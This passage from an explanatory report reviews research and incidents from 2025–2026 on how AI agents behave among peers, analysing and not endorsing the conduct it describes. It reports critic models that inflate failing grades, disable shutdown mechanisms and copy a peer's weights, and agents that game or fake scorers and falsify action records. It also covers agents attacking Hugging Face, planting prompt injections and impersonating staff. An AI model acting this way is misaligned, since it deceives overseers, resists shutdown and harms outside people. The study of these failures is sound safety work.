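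The messages are also a reason for caution. In one example from a team with ordinary instructions, an agent claimed a task that suited it and proposed that the two avoid duplicating work, as a good colleague would. Agents told to favour themselves wrote more incriminating messages, such as a plan to keep nudging the others towards the heavy work. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. Giving the pair a second channel that everyone can read could separate the two effects.

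Planning to collude was a poor predictor of success. Across the 19 models, the collusion rating correlated slightly negatively with the pair's advantage in both conditions. In the condition with self-serving instructions, 15 models had clearly higher ratings and four gained no advantage on average, so at most four talked more about collusion without gaining from it. Individual runs varied more than these averages, and Nakamura and colleagues report that agents who planned to collude often chose non-collusive actions.

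A coalition's success depended heavily on what its members could control. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually reached their goals, while departments acting alone often had too few options. Some coalitions with the supply agent were also told to benefit themselves without harming the overall result. In those runs, the team still performed about as well as in honest runs, so a manager who monitored only total output would not have noticed the collusion.

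The researchers tested two defences, reading the private channel and checking claims against shared records, and both significantly reduced collusion. Reading messages may not always work. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports, from work by Motwani and colleagues, that models can sometimes collude through messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, even when instructed not to. Checking claims is a useful second defence because it doesn't depend on understanding the messages.

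### Models that protect other models

The colluding agents in those experiments sought some gain of their own, whereas *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that broke their instructions for another AI's benefit. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz posted the study online around the end of March 2026. The paper is on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, so AlgeriaTech's *The Experiment That Shook AI Safety* seems to be mistaken in stating that it appeared in the journal *Science*.

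The experiments were set at a fictional AI company. One model, the "critic", had to grade another model's work or manage the files on a server. If it did the job correctly, the company would shut down the other model or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The instructions did not tell the critic to prevent this. The critic learned about its past dealings with the other model from a company file or a stored memory, which included a trust score for their relationship of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

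The six scenarios gave the critic different ways to interfere:

- In two grading tasks, the other model's work deserved a failing grade, and the critic could inflate it.
- In a third, the critic could also edit a settings file to switch off the shutdown mechanism.
- A fourth compared what the critic did when it had been told that people were monitoring it with what it did when it hadn't.
- In the last two, the critic had to leave behind or delete the other model's weights, and could copy them to another server instead.

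All eight models protected the other AI in at least some of these ways: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and the open models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7, all from Chinese companies. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports the most extreme rates. Gemini 3 Flash switched off the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro changed the date on the weight file to make the file qualify for transfer.

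The critics protected trusted peers most, but they also protected peers with a record of not cooperating to some degree. The presence of a peer also made most models more likely to protect themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average when it had information about a peer, compared with 1% when it had none.

Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly instead, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. An open refusal also obstructs the people in charge, but they know about it and can give the job to someone else, whereas a falsified grade leaves them believing that the check has worked.

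Dawn Song, who led the research, warned on X that a monitor protecting its peer in this way would break the whole oversight system, according to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*.

### Did the experiment invite the behaviour?

According to Axios, some critics argue that the results may depend on the experiment's design, and that the models may have recognised it as a simulation. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai expected the behaviour, because models learn from human writing and humans tend to protect each other. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute preferred to say that the models were "just doing weird things" that researchers should try to understand better.

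Earlier work makes the first objection plausible. Google DeepMind had found that models schemed to prevent their own shutdown largely because their prompts stressed the importance of the assigned goal. Without that language, the risk fell to almost nothing. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such emphasis. But the scenarios contained a record of a trusted partner and a deadly consequence for that partner, and a model trained on many stories about loyal friends could treat these as cues for a rescue.

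The comparison between peers is a partial answer to the objection. The task stayed the same, but the models protected a peer more when the record showed a more trusting relationship, so they weren't simply grading badly or misreading the files. But they would also do this if they were acting out a familiar story, so we can't tell from the comparison why the record mattered.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also frequently copied a peer's weights when it ran in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, programs that companies use to build agents. Testing in real software helps only a little, because the company and the model due to be shut down were still fictional.

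*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication by other researchers, repeated the main tests on five of the models. In most scenarios, protection again rose with trust. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points in places. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran that model with the same settings. The 99.7% figure comes from Gemini 3 Flash, so it is a poor guide to how often even that model would protect a peer today.

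The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, protection did not differ significantly between the human and the AI. This is the best evidence against the special loyalty among AIs that Hendrycks's argument about evolution would predict. It isn't conclusive, because the main tests used only 50 runs per condition, which can easily miss a difference of 10 points. The finding makes the behaviour less sinister but not harmless, because an AI that inflates a failing human's grade to save their job is also unreliable.

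Other results in *Peer Preservation in LLMs* count against any single explanation. More reasoning increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2. In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models tended to protect peers more than larger ones. The paper also tracks OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, through the later stages of its training. The model's combined rate of misbehaviour barely changed, from 16.3 to 15.1. Testing only for copying weights would have shown a large improvement, because that rate fell from 9.1 to 2.8, but the rate of behaving differently when unmonitored rose from 0.7 to 5.0.

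### What the data can reveal about motive

Potter has said that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and doesn't imply an intrinsic motive. The paper lists several possible causes, any of which could produce the same falsified grade: role-playing, patterns in the training data, safety training that taught models to avoid harm too broadly, or a real tendency to preserve others.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote in its reasoning that its own shutdown would leave its peer without a partner. In 99% of the Kimi K2.5 transcripts where the model misbehaved, its written reasoning included an acknowledgement that it was going against its instructions and a reason for doing so, which makes an accident unlikely in those cases. But another model classified the transcripts, and the reason a model writes down may not be what caused its action.

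Fish and colleagues' method could test this. Researchers could stop a run just before the critic acts, replace its sentences about the partner with neutral ones, and let it continue. If the critic then graded honestly, its stated concern probably helped cause the inflated grade. If it still inflated the grade, researchers would need to look for another cause, such as a tendency to avoid any action that leads to a deletion.

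### Friendship between AIs or disloyalty to people

The vending agents in the pricing experiments cheated each other whenever it was profitable, so friendship doesn't explain their collusion. A pricing agent that earns its owner more money is doing its job, so disloyalty doesn't quite explain it either. The collusion harms customers, whom the agent doesn't serve. Making such agents more obedient to their owners wouldn't protect customers unless the owners wanted to protect them.

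The law can give owners a reason to prevent their agents from colluding. Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, warned firms in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", as Fish and colleagues report. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, so giving such instructions can help. Owners should also check the prices, because an agent can recognise the rule and still break it, as Opus 5 did.

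Peer-preservation involves disloyalty to the people in charge, and it resembles friendship in that a good relationship makes it more likely. But Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals show that an AI can act on another's behalf without deceiving anyone. If the main problem is deception, developers could train models to object openly without changing their regard for other AIs. That would be less useful if every available AI supervisor objected, because no AI would then be willing to carry out the shutdown.

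Researchers could help separate the two problems by repeating the grading tasks and letting the critic ask a person to reconsider the shutdown, while making clear that the person's decision is final. Honest grading after a rejected appeal would show that regard for a peer can coexist with loyalty to people, while a falsified grade would show that having an honest way to object isn't enough.

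## Agents that joined forces or turned on other AI systems in 2026

In the peer-preservation tests, an agent learned about one other model from a file that researchers had written. In July 2026, by contrast, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI communicated with each other through a message board they had set up, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to contact each other or to attack anyone.

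OpenAI gave its account of the attack in a technical report in August 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts, which record what individual agents did and wrote in their private reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

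### How the agents found each other

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it broke in. Each agent had its own sandbox, a simulated computer without direct internet access. But the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software, where agents could leave text for others to read.

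Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the intended flaw is unusable in 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Frustration may not fully explain this, because agents with hard tasks also run for longer and have more time to come across other agents. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer took part more often.

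On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas on a message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many expressed excitement in their reasoning, and one wrote, "We've found other agents!" OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that joined the board were at most about 6% of them.

The early messages were mostly questions and attempts at real solutions, but the agents soon began to divide up the work. One agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, then sent out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found nine whose work could be traced to that agent. Agents also claimed ownership of shared files and vetoed each other's plans. After one accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing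 their messages cryptographically.

These arrangements often worked, but not always. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, received none and went ahead.

Agents in OpenAI's training runs had been leaving each other notes since May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the same service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. When the agents' traffic crashed the service on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, erasing the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July. A new board appeared within a day. The rebuild had not changed the models' tendency to write such messages, which OpenAI attributes partly to their training with helper agents.

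### What they wanted from Hugging Face

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have passed by submitting it, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that OpenAI would also have a second scorer read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way.

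Much of what followed came from this mistake. Agents called any agent that had already seen its calculated flag "poisoned", and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs. They looked for ways to replace the target program with an easier one, falsify the record of their own actions, or tamper with the grading. They hoped that Hugging Face held files from earlier tests that would show them how the scorer worked.

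On 10 July, an agent found publicly visible login details for Hugging Face accounts online. Early the next morning, it found a way to read private files on one of the company's servers. After another agent confirmed the method, hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. By 13 July, they had run their own commands on 41 of the worker programs that process Hugging Face's datasets and taken four private code repositories and some internal data.

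OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer. Wijk's team had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, counting every motive each agent expressed.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
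| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Login details or computing resources to share | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Most agents had both of the top two motives, so the accounts are compatible. About 60 agents were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or records, though the investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. Both groups wanted a passing score they hadn't earned.

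The attack didn't give the agents a general way to fool the scorer they imagined, and they still hadn't found one by 13 July. The agent that had handed out so many assignments hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the target programs. It sent other agents to look, but they found no connection, and it seemed to lose interest. By cooperating, the agents had spread both the calculated flags and the belief that using them would mean failure.

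### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some of the board's projects required an agent to risk its own task. In one, agents left scripts to report how the scorer behaved after they submitted their work. An agent stops running once it submits, so it could never use its own script's report. In another, agents tried to shut down their target programs to see whether an easier version would load instead. If it didn't, they would almost certainly fail the task.

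Recruiters looked for volunteers among agents with little budget left. In a hypothetical case, a volunteer has a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The group gives up 0.02 expected passes and gains 3. A selfish agent would still refuse, because none of those 3 would be its own. The public goods game has the same structure, and o1-mini agents contributed little in it.

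The agents at OpenAI often agreed. One accepted an experiment with the reasoning "We should obey collective", then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the results would save hundreds of others. The first agent noted that it didn't want to waste its remaining budget, but decided that fairness and the benefit to the group mattered more.

Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents free-riding on the work of others. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, OpenAI's o3 withheld information that it could have shared at no disadvantage to itself. But the main model in the attack had been through training meant to make it collaborate, and many of the volunteers believed they were already poisoned, so they had little to lose. The agent that first thought of the reporting scripts did have something to lose, and it deleted its own script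 minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

The gain of 3 passes in the example also counts only the benefit to the agents. It leaves out Hugging Face and OpenAI, and each pass on an impossible task would have misled OpenAI about what its model could do.

### How "peers doing it" entered their reasoning

Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that their actions were outside the task. Wijk and colleagues found no agent in the sample they checked that thought the attack was an intended part of the test. One agent noted that hacking outside systems was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

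The attack's rapid growth fits this kind of reasoning. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. Agents that discovered the board during the attack joined in very quickly.

But the same pattern could appear even if no agent cared what the others did. Hundreds of agents with the same problem had just learned of the same opportunity. About 95% of the attackers ran on the same model, so they were likely to respond similarly. The investigators' list of motives includes acting on an assignment and wanting to help, but not imitation. The quoted sentence shows that an agent could use its peers' behaviour as a justification, but not how many did.

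The agents also turned to each other for decisions that people should have made. One agent found an exposed private key and called on the board to contain the problem. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, while others saw no way to reach anyone but didn't look for one.

Peers could also hold an agent back. One agent with access to an email account considered writing to a researcher to ask for a private dataset, and asked the board for consent. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). The objection carried the name of the agent that had found the way into Hugging Face's server. That agent apparently considered it acceptable to break into a company but not to deceive a stranger.

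At least one agent under the same test conditions chose to take no part in the attack after recognising that another agent had probably uploaded the malicious datasets.

### The test conditions and the limits of the investigation

OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The agents also lacked the system prompts and automatic reviewer that OpenAI provides in its products. The main model was for internal research, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and collaborative and did not plan to release it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model run with reduced safeguards. According to Wijk and colleagues, neither was a "helpful-only" model, meaning one trained to comply with requests without the usual refusals.

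Security tools raised alerts in June and July, but OpenAI had focused its monitoring of agents' private reasoning on internal coding work rather than research tests like this one. OpenAI believes its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Ordinary safeguards might also have prevented most of the behaviour. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that agents using the software and system prompt from Codex, its coding product, attacked out-of-scope systems less than 1% as often. The rates from the July tests are therefore a poor guide to what customers' agents do. But if the agents in the preliminary tests worked alone, the result does not show how well agents would follow those instructions while hundreds of peers ignored them.

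Wijk and colleagues took no payment for their independent investigation, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

The bigger problem was the amount of material. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, and the investigators had six days at OpenAI. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. In one case, an attacker had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the concern might be overstated, partly because the attacker had approval from other agents on the board.

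Wijk and colleagues saw no analysis agent lie outright, but they can't rule out that reading about collusion made these agents more likely to collude. This matters most for conclusions about motive. For instance, they report that the attackers rarely reasoned about hiding from people, but a sympathetic analysis agent could have missed such reasoning. The counts of agents and messages depend much less on an analysis agent's judgement.

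In about 7% of the transcripts, agents also successfully tested ways to make the record show one action while they carried out another. Their stated aim was to fool the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but more thorough falsification would have been harder to detect.

### Agents that tried to steer other people's AIs

The agents at OpenAI influenced other agents taking the same test. Later that month, agents tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to influence strangers' AI systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

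| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of 43 runs would be a rate of 21% for Mythos 5, but the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used things that earlier ones had left behind.

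In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It used several invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the change. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might review the proposal. No person had asked the agent to write this prompt injection.

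The injection meant the attack could succeed even if a careful maintainer rejected the code, because a fooled assistant could carry it out while reviewing the code. The agent also sent messages and files meant to get people, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. A human maintainer refused the proposed change, and a member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but warns that in several cases little except human vigilance prevented it.

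Agents in the same set of runs also helped each other. One Mythos 5 agent published its own account's login details so that other agents taking the challenge could use the account, and later left them written instructions. Subsequent agents found and used these. Agents running on the same model thus treated other AIs as targets in one case and as partners in another, depending on what would help with the challenge. A general loyalty or hostility towards AIs would not explain both cases.

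AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not specifically told the agents to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a mistake in the setup also led agents to believe the challenge had no permitted solution, much like the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge as intended, so impossible tasks can't be the only cause.

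It is also unclear whether the agents knew their targets were real, and AISI calls its evidence mixed. iTnews quotes one agent's reasoning that GitHub, the website that hosts the project, was probably genuine, but the agent still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. If it thought the developers were fictional, its behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real, although the risk to the developers was the same.

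An agent can also steer an AI assistant by pretending to be someone else. In October 2026, agents in tests by Trajectory Labs impersonated staff to an AI assistant at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. An impostor's message can read exactly like an employee's, so an assistant that gives staff special access needs proof of identity beyond the message itself. Microsoft Research's "trust capture" attack exploited the same weakness, but people designed it, so it is not evidence that agents would adopt such a deception themselves.

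### Tests of peer influence

None of these incidents shows what the same agent would have done without its peers. To find out, researchers have to change the peers' behaviour while keeping everything else the same.

Check Point, a security vendor, tested how arguments and teammates' behavior affected rule-breaking by agents. Rule-breaking fell from 33% to between 9% and 17% after agents read arguments, but rose from 44% to 98% after they watched eight teammates change course. The sizes of the two effects are not directly comparable because the starting rates differed. A monitor that looked only for persuasive messages would miss the influence of teammates' behavior, which was the more dangerous of the two in this test.

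The second result could come from imitation or from a reasonable inference. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a rule no longer applies, and that each teammate is twice as likely to depart from the rule if that is true. Seeing eight teammates independently depart from it multiplies the odds by 2⁸, or 256, which raises the agent's estimate to about 97%. If the eight are copies that always make the same choice, they provide only one piece of evidence, and the estimate should rise to just 18%.

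So an agent that reasons well about independent colleagues can still make serious mistakes among copies of one model. Stating clearly that the rule still applies should correct an agent that mistakenly inferred otherwise, but might do little if the agent tends to conform. Repeating the test with that statement, and then with teammates that run on different models, would help distinguish the two explanations.

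Check Point's test provides limited evidence about everyday use because its agents broke a rule 33% or 44% of the time before any peer influence. The test situation itself already strongly encouraged violations. The same eight teammates might have much less effect on a rule that agents almost always follow. Check Point is also a security vendor with a commercial interest in showing that agents need protection, so an independent replication would be valuable.

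AE Studio, a software company that also does AI-safety research, tested whether a swarm of agents could get other agents to act unsafely. Across 181 trials, the swarm got agents to post a secret token, which works like a password, in 15% of cases, versus 2% in the comparison condition. It got them to run an untrusted script in 24% of cases, versus 0%.

The evidence is stronger for the script than for the token. Even if the trials were split into four equal groups of about 45 to cover both requests, the script result would be 11 agents in one group and none in the other, a difference that would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 experiments. The token result would be about seven agents against one, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Both results would be more convincing if the groups were larger.

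Most agents resisted the swarm in these trials, whereas nearly all of Check Point's agents broke the rule after watching their teammates do so. The two tests involved different actions, so the results don't show that one kind of influence is generally stronger. Models may have learned to avoid familiar dangers such as posting a secret or running a stranger's script, while breaking a rule alongside teammates could look more like an ordinary change of plan.

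A 24% success rate is still high for an attacker who can approach many agents, though copies of one model might all refuse or all comply. The risk also depends on whether an attacker could assemble the swarm. On a public forum, one person could run all the swarm's accounts, but inside a company, an attacker would first have to take over several agents or add new ones.

### Malice, the task and imitation

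The transcripts show some restraint by the agents, rather than attempts to do damage that didn't help with their tasks, so malice is probably not the best explanation. One agent had enough access to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but decided against it on ethical grounds, although it kept using the stolen login details. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

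The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent. That clears the company of planning an attack, but not of leaving the tests running after the first alert.

The agents acted without malice, but some still tried to mislead others in order to complete their tasks. Some agents at OpenAI gave harmful code a harmless description, and when someone publicly challenged the agent in AISI's test, it edited its earlier activity to look innocent.

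The task explains most of the attack on Hugging Face. The great majority of agents on the board had tasks that no model had solved, and nearly all the joiners examined were looking for something to help them pass. Their training had also sometimes rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. OpenAI found that the agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and was rewarded for the result. Similar cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the main model.

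The task is a worse explanation for the agents that helped others when they had nothing left to win themselves. The first volunteers also had nobody to imitate, so a learned habit of collaboration is more plausible. Imitation best fits the agents that joined once the attack was under way, and Check Point's result makes it more credible that seeing others take part influenced them. But their tasks also gave those agents a reason to join, and the transcripts can't show whether imitation or the task would have been enough alone.

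A controlled version of the board could test whether agents cheat because they see others do it or because their tasks are impossible. Researchers could give some agents solvable tasks and others impossible ones, then let half of each group read about a way to cheat and the other half also see hundreds of agents using it. If agents with solvable tasks cheated only when they saw others cheating, imitation would be the likely cause. If seeing others cheat made no difference and only agents with impossible tasks cheated, the impossible tasks would be enough to explain the cheating.

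Agents can benefit from an earlier attack without copying it or knowing who carried it out. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared software service. The new agents used these to regain administrator access, and an alert from OpenAI's security tools finally led the company to stop the tests.

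## Building agents that cooperate without being exploited, from 2025

The agents on OpenAI's message board took assignments from strangers, and hundreds of them joined an attack. More suspicious agents might have refused, but they would also be worse at working together, because most requests between agents are honest. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure how much cooperation an agent has to give up to become hard to exploit.

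### The security tax

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents. A manager called Atlas handed out work, and the others reviewed research, wrote code or operated a robot. Once an ordinary project had started, the researchers sent one agent a malicious message. One version claimed that terrorists had taken over the laboratory and that the agents had to neutralise some chemicals at once, but following its instructions would cause an explosion.

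The researchers tried two defences. One was a general safety instruction in every agent's system prompt. The other, which they call a vaccine, was a planted memory of receiving an unrelated malicious request and handling it safely. Each defence had a passive form, in which the agent only resists, and an active form, in which it also alerts the other agents.

To measure the downside, the researchers gave six odd but harmless requests to 30 agents with a history of normal work.

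| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive planted memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active planted memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made explosions rarer but also made the agents much less willing to help. The planted memories didn't reduce that willingness, and the active one protected the laboratory about as well as the instructions did. With 180 simulations per defence, the differences among the top three are too small to rank them. The "tax" in the paper's title therefore applies to only some of the defences.

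Whether the added security justifies the lost cooperation depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. If the laboratory gets 1,000 unusual but harmless requests for every attack, agents given the passive instruction refuse 348 more of those requests and cause 0.105 fewer explosions on average. That is about 3,300 extra refusals for each explosion prevented. A chemistry laboratory might accept that, but an office whose agents can do little damage probably wouldn't.

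Results differed widely between models. With either instruction, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o caused no explosions in 36 simulations, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1% or 16.7%, depending on the instruction. The passive planted memory also prevented every explosion, and acceptance stayed at 91.7%. The same memory made no difference for GPT-4o mini, and half of its simulations still ended in an explosion. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the instructions increased explosions from five in 36 simulations to 10 or 12, depending on the instruction.

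A planted memory may work better than a general instruction to watch for anything suspicious, because the memory gives the agent an example of a malicious request, while the instruction also covers requests that are merely unusual. But this defence relies on agents believing a false record of their own past. An attacker who could edit an agent's memory could add a false record in which the agent had obeyed a malicious request.

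Results on newer models suggest that safety measures still make agents less useful, but the loss can be fairly small. Talokar et al.'s safety prompt made Qwen3-Next much less harmful and only slightly worse at harmless tasks. The warning against mind viruses also worked well, though it too could make agents less useful to honest colleagues.

These tests measured different things from the laboratory study, so they can't show that the tax has fallen. Peigné and colleagues tested only OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier, with 12 fairly simple attack messages. They also acknowledge that accepting odd requests is an imperfect measure of teamwork. A better test would use current models and record how much of the original project the team completes under each defence, with and without an attack.

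### Deciding whom to believe

An agent that could tell honest colleagues from dishonest ones wouldn't have to be suspicious of everyone. Anthropic tested this ability in two experiments published in August 2026.

In the first, a listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a situation it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts each reported part of the truth to it, but one lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered. The reports overlapped, so the listener could catch the liar by comparing them, but its instructions didn't mention that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

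In the second experiment, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two properties to buy, and then voted. The facts they all had favoured the worse option. Individual agents also had facts that nobody else did, and these showed that the other option was better. The group could choose correctly only if an informed agent spoke up and the rest abandoned what looked like a consensus.

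A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups running on the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The shared facts had misled most groups, and discussion didn't correct the mistake.

Making agents more suspicious would help in the first experiment and hurt in the second. Suppose three colleagues recommend option A and one recommends option B. If the one is a liar, the agent should choose A, but if the one has extra information, it should choose B. Suppose each case occurs half the time, and the agent sides with the lone colleague with probability *q*. Its chance of being right is:

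0.5 × (1 − *q*) + 0.5 × *q* = 0.5

No value of *q* does better than a coin toss, but an agent that could correctly identify which case it was in 90% of the time would be right 90% of the time.

The content of a report can help an agent tell a lying scout from an informed colleague. A lie eventually contradicts something other scouts observed, while an informed colleague adds facts the others never had. But a clever liar could stick to claims nobody else can check. The agent would then need other evidence, such as the colleague's record or a source outside the group.

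Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so a model can become less gullible without ignoring lone dissenters. But in AISI's tests, it also took more unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations than any other model. An agent that understands why people trust a source may also be better at deceiving them.

Anthropic found that all the models it tested understood, in the abstract, that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus can be wrong, but they didn't reliably act on this without being reminded. Repeating both experiments with a reminder would show whether the problem is mostly habit. If the reminder improved the first result but worsened the second, it would be acting as a general instruction to be suspicious.

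### Agents that warn each other

Agents could also protect each other by sharing what they learn about attacks. In *Red-teaming a network of agents*, one agent's manifesto about privacy gave other agents wording they could use to refuse attacks. Two further studies from 2026 found mixed evidence on how well such help works.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents their own email accounts, files and computers, and let 20 researchers try to break them over two weeks in February. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The paper lists ten vulnerabilities and six safety behaviours, including some agents sharing warnings with each other. But agents also used the same channels to spread unsafe practices and libellous claims.

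The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and one clear example is enough to prove that a weakness exists, so their study doesn't show how often agents warn each other or how much the warnings help. People also started most of the agents' actions, so the results are a poor guide to what agents would do on their own.

The second study, *Emergence World 2*, ran longer with less human direction. Emergence AI, which helps businesses build AI applications, released it on 15 September 2026, according to Barkley's *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (2026). Inc. Russia, a business publication, describes eight virtual towns of ten agents each. Seven towns each ran on a single model, and the eighth mixed several. The agents earned money, voted on laws and kept memories from day to day. Most towns ran for 16 days, but the Grok 4.3 town died out on the fourth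 day, when its agents ran out of energy.

Between the fourth and seventh days, the researchers attacked the other seven towns in three waves. First, an unknown sender posted a link to a malicious page. Then came a similar message, supposedly from another resident. In the third wave, the malicious instructions were in the message itself, so an agent no longer had to open a link.

In all seven towns, agents recognised the threat and warned the others. Some still kept using the malicious content, and a few saved it to long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried to open the link again about 46 hours after the attack ended. According to Techno-Science, a science news site, a check right after the attack could have given the impression that the problem was over.

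A warning can become separated from the link it warns about. An agent may give the warning in a conversation but save the link to a memory file. If it later reads only the file, it sees a useful-looking address with no sign that it is dangerous. A warning that quotes the full address could even spread it to the memories of agents that never received the original message.

Even a warning that works on most agents may not protect the group. Suppose any one of ten agents can cause the damage, and each independently has a 30% chance of following a malicious link. The chance that at least one follows it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If a warning cuts each agent's chance to 10%, the group's chance is still 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Getting the group's chance below 5% would require cutting each agent's chance to about 0.5%. Having agents report the link to software that blocks it for everyone would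 be more reliable.

False alarms spread too. On the tenth day, the researchers showed every agent a memo, forged in the name of the town's administrator, saying that people were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the town. According to Inc. Russia, no town's agents checked the claim before they began to act. The Gemini 3.5 Flash town passed a law to preserve its legacy within 78 minutes. Some agents in the DeepSeek v4 Pro town investigated and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. The agents in the Claude Opus 4.8 town took two days to publish a correction.

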